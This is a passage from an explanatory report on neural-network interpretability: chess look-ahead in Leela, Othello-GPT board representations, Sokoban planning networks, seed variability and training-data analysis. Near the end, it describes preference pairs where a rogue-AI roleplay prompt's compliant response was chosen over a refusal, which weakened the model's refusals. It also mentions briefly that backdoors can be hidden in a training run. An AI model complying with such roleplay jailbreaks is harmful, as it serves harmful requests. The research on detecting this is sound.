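Activation patching needs a second input to take activations from, and the team also used the weak network to choose it. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept a variant only if it lowered the full network's probability for the old best move to below 10 per cent but barely lowered the weak network's. From these they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. The two boards differ in a detail that strongly affects only the full network's output, so patching between them should reveal what that network does beyond simple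 patterns.

### The square of a move that nobody has played yet

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting both sides' moves. The altered board for this puzzle differs from the original on h6.

The team patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, the output depended most on h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers, it depended most on h4, which the rook doesn't reach until the third move. In the late layers, it depended most on g6, where the first move lands.

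The same pattern held across the puzzles. The team measured each effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The team compared this with the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, a group that excludes the altered square and the landing square of the first move. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37.

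One attention head, L12H12, seemed to carry this information back to the first move's landing square. For each position, the head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention values, one for each ordered pair of squares. The team zeroed the one value that links the landing squares of the third and first moves. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 values had a much smaller effect.

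The team also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked the flow of information from the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would arrive there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to use these heads partly to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached.

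Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each square y the score

aᵧᵀ M a₁ + c,

where aᵧ is the list of activations on y, a₁ is the list on the first move's landing square, and training sets the matrix M and the constant c. The highest-scoring square was the right one 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92 per cent applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have a predictable continuation. The patching and ablation results are stronger evidence of looking ahead, because they show that the output depends on this information.

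Jenner and colleagues could not describe the procedure the network uses to find the continuation. They didn't know why it stores a move mainly on the square where the piece lands, or why the square of the opponent's reply matters so little. They also hadn't tested whether the network compares several continuations. Their puzzles were much harder than typical positions.

### What later analysts added

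Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reused the fine-tuned network and grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 turned out to be less general than the averages suggest. It matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, especially if that third move is checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The filter had favoured sacrifices, so the original average made L12H12 look more important than it would have in an unfiltered collection.

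Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the third-move square of one continuation often made the network favour the other. This is evidence that the network weighs alternatives. Cruz doesn't claim to have settled whether the network really plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

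Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation ended after each layer. Surprisingly, an intermediate layer had the right move in many puzzles that the network got wrong. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

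The network still looked ahead in these cases. The third move's square still mattered, L12H12 still carried its information, and a probe could find the move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network's forecast of the result also favoured the position after the right move in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles. But 87 per cent of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

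Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they steered the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously got wrong and failed 129 it had previously solved. The preference for safety is evidently a cause of the errors, although nobody has shown how the weights produce it. It may also help in ordinary games. The network's rating in a test tournament fell from 2268 to 1670 without its last layer, where most of the overriding happens.

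Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the whole computation in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained a sparse substitute for each part of every layer. Like a sparse autoencoder, each substitute uses only a few active features at a time, but it imitates what the part computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently individual features and neurons responded to one kind of situation. Features averaged 4.15 for one kind of substitute and 3.73 for the other, while the network's own neurons averaged 2.05.

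In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the team switched it on at h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3 per cent, as expected if the network uses the feature to detect defenders. The strangest influence came from White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. Deleting the feature for that pawn raised the probability of the queen move to 90.6 per cent.

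Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations, much as Sandmann and colleagues found in the older version. The pawn clearly has an influence, but the explanation for it is less certain, because the experiments meant to confirm the intermediate steps moved the probabilities by less than four percentage points. Some features remain uninterpretable, and the chess rules written to describe the tactical features were often right only about 70 per cent of the time.

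### Black and white, or mine and yours

Leela's developers made one part of the analysis easier by having the network's input mark each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black. Another game-playing network learned a similar code during training, and the first people to examine that network missed it.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles and flip opposing discs that they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Given only the moves so far, such as "A4", it had to predict a legal next move. Its first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers built the network to study it, so it is a less typical case than Leela, but they did not design its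 weights to be easy to explain.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board, which is not part of its input. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations, had error rates of at least 20 per cent, while probes with an extra layer of units had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. When they changed the activations until a probe with the extra layer gave a different board, the network's moves changed to fit that board. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

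The first conclusion has held up, but the second depended on the labels. Suppose one direction in the activations is +1 when a tile holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc:

| Disc on the tile | Player to move (t) | "Mine or yours" (m) | "Black or white" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black (+1) | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black (+1) | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White (−1) | −1 | +1 |
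| White | White (−1) | +1 | −1 |

In every row, b = m × t. A linear probe can't compute b from m and t, because no weighted sum of m and t plus a constant c is positive for both black rows and negative for both white ones. When the values for the two black rows are added, m and t cancel, leaving 2c. The two white rows also add up to 2c, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with an extra layer succeeds because it can compute the product.

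*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda found this code in about 20 hours, using the weights, data and software that Li and colleagues had released. He noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This pattern makes sense if the neuron distinguishes "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white.

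Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then measured the difference on the original network. At its best layer, a linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was right 75.0 per cent of the time, and a probe with an extra layer was right 98.7 per cent of the time. A linear probe that classified squares as mine, yours or empty reached 99.6 per cent. They also changed the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations in each layer. When they flipped a disc in this way, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors per position, judged by the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated method of Li and colleagues and 2.72 with no intervention.

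Wattenberg was an author of both studies, so this wasn't purely outside work, but Nanda, who made the discovery, had no part in training the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later reported that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" works even on a one-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

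The explanation is incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty tiles are legal moves. But altering the represented board still changes the network's moves late in the game, so it seems to use more than one method.

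### Skin lesions and proteins

A program can calculate the correct Othello board for any list of moves, which gives a probe exact labels. No such calculation exists for which features of a photograph should matter in diagnosing skin cancer, so DeGrave, Cai and colleagues relied on dermatologists to describe what five existing classifiers responded to (*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, 2023). The task was to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from conditions that look like it.

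Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes the classifiers as used in academia and commercially by consumers. One had won the 2020 SIIM-ISIC competition, but the team worked with a retrained version, which may differ from the winner. They published the retrained version's weights in *Dermatology AI audit* (2023), along with the weights of the image generators they had trained for the audit.

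For each classifier, a generator altered photographs so that they still looked like skin lesions but received a different prediction. The dermatologists compared the versions and described the changes in medical terms. The classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so two photographs of the same mole could receive different scores.

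Here the experts chose their words after seeing what changed the output, whereas Li and colleagues had to pick labels before training their probes. This reduces the risk of imposing the wrong categories, but dermatologists may still overlook a change they have no term for. If a generated picture changes both the pigment and the colour balance, somebody has to vary them separately to find out which one affects the output.

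The protein model ESM-2 raises the same naming problem on a larger scale. It learned from protein sequences by filling in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules, and these features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered 15 concepts.

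The names came from a public database where biologists record what is known about each part of a protein. A feature without a match could be a real biological pattern that nobody has described or a by-product of the autoencoder. We can't tell which from the weights, though a laboratory experiment might show it.

### The handicaps of an outsider

Some difficulties in these cases come from design choices that the developers never explained in a paper. For example, a transformer regularly rescales its activations to keep them in a manageable range. Most modern transformers rescale only a copy that goes into each layer, but Leela rescales the activations that pass from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues would have liked to compare the two designs, but no Leela network with the modern design exists. For the developers' choice, they cite a message on the project's Discord server.

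Even a training choice made without much thought can affect a later analysis. Othello-GPT's code was based on software inspired by GPT-2, so its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Nanda suspects that dropout made parts of the network able to substitute for one another. When he patched one component, the last layer seemed to compensate. An analyst who didn't know about the dropout might see a small effect and wrongly conclude that the component was unimportant.

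Leela's rescaling also breaks the logit lens, a standard method that reads a network's provisional answer after each layer. In most language models, an analyst can send the activations from any layer straight to the output step. In Leela, this would skip the later rescaling, which the output step depends on. Sandmann and colleagues instead set the contributions of the later layers to zero and kept the rescaling. They tested whether the provisional moves were meaningful by running games between the layers. Ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to 2268 for the whole network, so the moves were not noise.

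The inputs are harder to get right, because they determine what an analyst can discover. Jenner and colleagues had a good reason to exclude puzzles that the network failed to solve, but this also excluded every case in which it found the right move and then discarded it. The altered boards have a similar weakness, because they reveal only differences between a strong network and one particular weak one, not anything the two do in the same way.

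Later analysts don't have to repeat all of this work. Jenner and colleagues published their code, and Cruz could start with their fine-tuned network and 22,000 of their puzzles. Cruz's experiments took two days on a single consumer graphics card.

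## Explaining a retrained copy when the original was not shared

The chess and Othello analysts could download the networks they wanted to explain. Often, though, researchers publish only a paper describing how they built and trained a network. Goworek and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale, because the MIT team had not released the trained networks it used as baselines. An analyst can instead train a new network from the published description and explain that one.

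The argument for studying a retrained copy is that it comes from the same recipe as the original and behaves the same way, so the original probably works the same way inside. This can fail if the recipe differs from the original in ways the paper doesn't reveal, if the behaviour matches only on the few figures the paper reports, or if one recipe can lead to several mechanisms. The two delivery networks that both compute |x1 − x2| prove that equal behaviour doesn't guarantee equal mechanisms. But they were written by hand, so they don't show how often training produces networks that behave alike and work differently, which is what matters here.

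### A network that seemed to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play the game in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They used reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they lead to reward, and gave the networks no simulator of the game and no search program. Their best all-round design has three layers that run three times before every move, and it keeps a memory from one move to the next.

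After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99 per cent of ordinary levels it had never seen. It also did about 5 per cent better on harder levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. They took such results as signs of planning, but deliberately defined planning by behaviour and left open what happened inside the network. In their paper, they announce the puzzle levels, some videos of trained networks and a playable demo, but don't mention releasing the weights.

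Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues therefore trained their own version at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and published its weights (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Bush, Chung and colleagues trained another, mostly at Cambridge (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). One author worked on both papers.

### How close the copies are

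| | Original | Berkeley copy | Cambridge copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 80 × 80 colour picture | 10 × 10 colour picture, one pixel per square | 8 × 8 grid of symbols |
| Reward for each step taken | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Actions | Five, not listed | Four moves | Four moves or standing still |
| Training steps | 1 billion | 2 billion | 250 million |
| Unseen ordinary levels solved | 99% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

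The difference in the step penalty probably comes from the original paper. Guez and colleagues give the penalty as −0.01 but say that they follow the rewards of an earlier paper, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which sets it at −0.1. One copy uses −0.01 and the other uses −0.1. Finishing a level earns 10 points, and twenty wasted steps lose 0.2 points at the smaller penalty and 2 points at the larger, so the choice affects how many steps a network can waste without losing much of its reward.

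The network's size was also unclear. The original paper lists 2,042,376 weights for this design, but the Berkeley copy has 1,285,125. Taufeeque and colleagues asked the original authors, who confirmed privately that the copy was of comparable size and that some of the published numbers were typographical errors.

The Berkeley copy's behaviour matches the published results. After a billion training steps, it solved 99.2 per cent of the ordinary levels, and six steps of forced waiting improved its success on harder levels by 4.7 per cent. The team extracted the original learning curves from the paper's PDF file and found that their own were compatible. Achieving this match took some effort, since another group's copy had learned more slowly and levelled off lower. The Berkeley curves for a smaller network of the same family did not match the originals and fluctuated much more.

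These are all averages over thousands of levels. Two networks can both solve 99 per cent of levels in different ways, and without the original, nobody could compare the copy's moves with the original's one by one.

### A plan that can be read and changed

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions trace routes from boxes to targets. The probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

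To find out whether the network uses this information, they edited the activations. A probe with weights p gives a list of activations h the score h·p, and the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen value α is

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) · p / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the score is 4 and α is 30, the added term contributes exactly 26.

These edits changed the network's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck, which the network tended not to make. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. A similar probe for the player's movements was also fairly accurate, but editing the information it read changed the action in only 7.1 per cent of cases. The network evidently acts much more on the planned routes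 of the boxes than on the information read by the player probe.

### Walking in circles

The Berkeley copy sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such episodes on levels of medium difficulty, most of them starting within the first five steps. They suspected that circling gave the network more time to compute.

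Several tests supported this. On hard levels, the plan's accuracy was 51 out of 100 when a circle began, compared with 68 at matching moments in games without one, and the plan improved faster than usual after the circle began. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the team replaced individual circles with an equally long wait, the network followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60 per cent of levels.

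An analyst with only the weights and a copy of the game could have done all of that. But the tests don't show whether training rewards the circling or merely fails to remove it. To find out, the team trained new networks that could also stand still. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1, and each step spent standing still carried a penalty set between 0.05 and 0.1. If networks circle to gain time, they should switch to standing still when its penalty is smaller, without wasting more steps overall. As predicted, the networks stood still more as the penalty for it shrank, and the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same.

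This experiment needs the whole training set-up, so the owners of a copy could do more here than somebody who had received only the original weights. However, the evidence comes from new networks, which solved between 60 and 70 per cent of medium levels, and it is more about what the training set-up tends to produce than about what any one network does.

The circling is also the finding that is least safe to apply to the original. Guez and colleagues mention five actions in Sokoban without naming them, and the fifth is probably standing still, as in the Cambridge copy. If so, the original could wait instead of walking in circles, and its penalty for waiting may have been a tenth of the Berkeley penalty. It is reasonable to guess that the original spends extra steps on computing when its plan is poor, but not that it walks in circles.

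### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the same Berkeley copy plans. The most important part of its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, which the team calls path channels, the numbers record planned movements. For example, one channel has high numbers on squares from which a box will be pushed to the right.

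Wiping what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. The smaller number of channels doesn't fully explain the smaller drop, since wiping 37 path channels picked at random cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds its plan in small steps. It first marks a few squares next to each box and each target. Kernels, small blocks of weights that the network applies at every square, then extend the marks in a straight line, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other kernels make turns, but their weights are smaller, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight on. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a dead-end route and erase it, letting another route grow. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker,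 and a route that connects a box to a target survives.

If this account is right, the network picks short routes only because they connect first, not because it measures their length. The team tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, starting the network with all but the last two squares of each route drawn in. It chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The account also suggested that the network failed on large boards because the marks faded before the two ends could meet. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25.

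The explanation has gaps. The team could not label 21 of the channels and doesn't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They also found that irrelevant changes to a level can alter the plan the network chooses.

The two papers also lean in different directions on whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best. In 2024 the team concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. A year later the team described competing routes in the same network and likened their strengths to estimates of value. Bush and colleagues, using probes on the Cambridge copy, had meanwhile reported a strong resemblance to a search from both ends at once. The Berkeley network hadn't changed between the two papers, so part of the disagreement must come from the tools and definitions. This uncertainty also applies to any conclusion an analyst carries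 over to the original.

### The same recipe with other seeds

The Berkeley team also checked four more networks, trained from different seeds. A program labelled a channel as part of the plan if the channel predicted future movements well enough. It labelled 28, 36, 35 and 33 channels in the four networks, compared with the 38 that the team labelled by hand in the first network. All four had kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards, and most showed the pattern in which competing directions suppress each other.

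This is good evidence that the first network was not unusual, but the check was narrower than the original analysis. The team searched for structures it already knew, so it was very unlikely to find a different method working alongside them. The program's labels are also rough. It scored 73.7 out of 100 when tested on how well it found the channels that people had identified by hand in the first network.

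Four successes are also compatible with a success rate well below 100 per cent. If only 47 per cent of training runs produced these structures, four new runs would still all have them about one time in twenty, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. The first network can't count as a fifth success because the team used it to decide what to look for.

The Cambridge copy adds evidence that more seeds can't, because it was trained with a different recipe. It receives symbols instead of pictures, has the smaller step penalty, can stand still, and had an eighth of the training. Bush and colleagues could nevertheless read planned box movements from single squares with a simple probe, and they could steer the network by changing them. Taufeeque and colleagues even found a readable plan in a network of another design, which has no memory and so can't gain anything by waiting. The two copies cover both readings of the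 original paper's disputed step penalty, and the plan appears in both copies.

### How much seeds can change

Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case, because a grid-shaped network suits a game played on a grid. Earlier work on other networks gave more reason for caution.

D'Amour and colleagues (2022) described the problem as underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score don't determine which network training produces. They trained sets of networks that differed only in their seeds and scored almost equally on the usual test. On eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, these networks differed much more. So two networks can match on every published figure and still behave differently on inputs that nobody tried.

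*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, showed that networks can get every answer right and still use different mechanisms. Small networks learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Two methods emerged, both of which place the numbers on a circle. The "clock" method adds the two angles. The "pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction. Halfway between 9 and 5 is the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, which wraps around to 2. For opposite numbers, such as 3 and 9, the halfway point is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the method has to combine several circles of different kinds.

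Which method a network learned depended on settings such as its width and how it used attention, and some networks used both methods. If a paper omits one of these settings, a network rebuilt from it could learn a different method from the original. The test score would not reveal the difference, but the output probabilities might, because the pizza method gives less confident answers for numbers that are nearly opposite.

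Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the language model GPT-2 trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other versions. A statement about a particular neuron therefore can't be carried over from one version to another. The mechanisms may still be the same, because two networks can hold the same information in different combinations of neurons.

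The largest recent comparison is van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. It covers five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled. Within each size, accuracy was mostly consistent, but the individual answers were less so. The researchers measured agreement with

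κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. On a question with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. These are small models that get many questions wrong, and stronger ones would probably agree more often. Still, a copy with the right accuracy may give a different answer to more than a third of the questions.

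More reassuringly, probes for grammar, names and topics performed similarly across seeds, and this information became readable at about the same stage of training. But two of the fifty runs, both among the ten largest models, were outliers whose training error had jumped suddenly partway through. An analyst who trains only one copy could get such a run and would have nothing to compare it with. Van der Wal and colleagues didn't compare circuits, so their results don't show whether the models computed their answers in the same way.

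### What carries over to the original

Whether a retrained copy can stand in for the original depends on whether the question is about a training recipe or one particular network. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether training without a model of the game can produce planning. Their learning curves are averages over five runs, so "the original" is a group of networks, and the copies are more networks from nearly the same recipe. For that question, a copy is almost as good as the original. The Berkeley and Cambridge networks show that such training can produce a plan that guides the network's moves, regardless of what the 2019 networks contain.

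Claims about the 2019 networks themselves have to be weaker. They very probably hold a readable plan of box movements, since that finding held across changes of seed, input, penalty and even design. They probably build the plan by extending routes from both ends, though the detailed evidence for this comes from one recipe in one laboratory. Findings about which channel does what don't carry over, because the order of channels is arbitrary and changes with the seed.

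Query access to the original would help a good deal. A mechanism found in a copy often predicts particular mistakes, as Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did. If the original makes the same odd mistakes on the same inputs, the two networks are more likely to share a mechanism than if they only have similar scores. For the Sokoban network, researchers could start by checking the published videos for pauses early in difficult levels.

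A copy is least useful when somebody suspects a fault in one particular network. If a bank's loan network treats certain applicants badly because of an error in its training records, a copy trained on clean records won't have the fault. Similarly, if a backdoor was hidden in the random numbers used in training, a copy trained with different random numbers won't have it. In either case, finding no fault in the copy wouldn't be evidence that the bank's network is sound.

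## Training data and checkpoints: explaining where a behaviour came from

A network's weights can show what it does but seldom why it learned to do it, because different training histories can lead to the same weights, as with the delivery network and its missing minus signs. Analysts can use training data to tell which history occurred, and checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. They also need data for the more basic task of choosing which inputs to study the network on.

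### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many sentences through the network and read the ten that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. With questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. With passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with a date. With sentences from novels, the ones that activated it most included people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

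Anyone with only one of these collections could have labelled the neuron with confidence. To see how general the problem was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had activated anything or were drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons but only 14 per cent of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Both annotators also found patterns for 82 per cent of randomly chosen directions in the space of activations, although nobody would expect such directions to mean anything. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning.

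The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic. In the same way, "north" doesn't mean mountains or sea, even though the northernmost towns of Italy are in the Alps and those of Norway are on the Arctic coast.

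Some trends did hold within a collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend for 27.0 per cent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in one set of Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4 per cent in both.

Somebody with a network's training data knows what kinds of text it contains, and in what proportions, and can check a label against all of them. Having BERT's training data wouldn't have prevented the mistake by itself, because its two sources, Wikipedia and novels, still suggested different meanings for neuron 221.

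### Explaining a network when the data is missing

Authors sometimes can't share their data, for example because it contains medical records. Marton and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Neural Networks Without Access to Training Data*, work from the weights alone. They train a second network to translate a network's weights into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. This is the kind of translator Atkinson wanted. The translator learns from networks trained on artificial data and can then produce a tree for a new network without any sample inputs. When no training data was available, it did better than the usual ways of fitting a surrogate model.

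The decision tree is a surrogate, so Rudin's objections apply to it. The method also depends on how closely the artificial data resembles the real data. Suppose a bank trained its loan network on applicants who earn between 20,000 and 60,000 a year, but the artificial applicants earn up to a million. Most of the questions in a small tree might then be about incomes the bank never sees. Marton and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using more realistic distributions, but somebody still has to guess what is realistic. The tree also can't show why the network learned its rule.

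### The tokens that GPT-3 couldn't repeat

Even when analysts have found exactly where a network behaves oddly, they may need its training data to explain why. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying the embeddings of GPT-2 and a related open model. An embedding is the list of weights that a language model looks up when it reads a token, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 embeddings. They found that some very strange tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", had embeddings close to the average of all the embeddings. GPT-3 used the same set of tokens, and when they asked it to repeat one of these strings, it often gave a different word, avoided the question or insulted them. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it tended to give "distribute".

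The embeddings suggested that training had hardly touched these tokens, much like the rare tokens that Astra noticed in a poisoned model, but they couldn't explain why the tokens were in the vocabulary. To explain that, people had to find out where the strings came from. Several were usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Developers choose a vocabulary by counting frequent strings in a body of text, and these names must have appeared often enough to get their own tokens. The text then used to train the model presumably contained few or none of those posts.

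OpenAI hadn't published that text in full, so the last step remained an inference. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo could check the general idea on an Olmo model because its training text is public. They compared signs in the weights that a token was poorly trained with how often that token occurred in the text, and the two largely agreed.

### How Goodfire predicts what training will change

Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) defines full openness as publishing the training data, code, methods, checkpoints, evaluations and documentation as well as the weights. The startup Goodfire has made the fullest use of this openness so far, in a study of Olmo's preference data.

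Preference data consists of prompts with two responses each, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them near the end of training to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. DPO doesn't specify why one response is better, so if the chosen responses also happen to contain more emojis, the model may learn to use emojis.

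Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to find such side effects before training starts. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging. The main version works as follows:

1. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the model as it is before DPO. This gives about 65,000 features, and they group those that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. One cluster might stand for refusals and another for religious texts.
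2. They run both responses of every pair through the model and record which features are active.
3. They sort the pairs into 512 topics according to the features in either response. They ignore which response was the chosen one, since otherwise the next step would only rediscover how they had sorted the pairs.
4. For each pair, they score each cluster of features. A feature counts +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the cluster.
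5. They compare the average score within a topic with the average over all other topics. They keep a difference only if it points the same way in both halves of the data.
6. A language model writes a label for each topic and cluster, and people read the examples behind the largest differences.

Suppose a cluster has ten features for refusing. In one pair, seven are active only in the rejected response, one only in the chosen response, and two in both. The pair's score is (1 − 7)/10 = −0.6. If pairs about crime stories average −0.4 on this cluster and all other pairs average 0.05, the difference is −0.45. The prediction is that DPO will make the model refuse less often when asked for a crime story.

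To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's data and compared its responses before and after DPO. The predicted changes accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes across clusters (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58. These are good results, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself, and predicting a model's behaviour is easier on familiar prompts than on unfamiliar ones.

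### Tracing the lost refusals

One prediction in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* was that DPO would weaken refusals, and it did. The researchers found preference pairs in which the rejected response refused a harmful request and the chosen one complied. A typical prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer, and the chosen response does so.

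To rank all the pairs this way, Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gave a direction v. The refusal score of a response is the largest value of h·v over its tokens, where h is the list of activations at a token. They then sorted the pairs by how far the rejected response's score exceeded the chosen one's. The pairs at the top should do most to train the model out of refusing.

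They tested the diagnosis by removing the top 5 per cent, about 13,000 pairs, and repeating DPO from the same checkpoint. They also tried keeping every pair and correcting the objective, so that training minimised

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)).

Here σ(z) is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and Δ measures how much training has shifted the model towards the chosen response. The numbers s⁺ and s⁻ are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and β and λ are constants.

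At the start of training Δ is 0, so without the correction every pair pushes on the model with strength σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose λ is −5 and a pair's chosen response complies while its rejected response refuses, with s⁺ − s⁻ = −1. The correction adds 5, and the push shrinks to σ(−5), or about 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect. If the chosen response refuses instead and the difference is +1, the push nearly doubles, to about 0.993.

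The results for two Olmo models were as follows, with the best setting of each method where the researchers tried several:

| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
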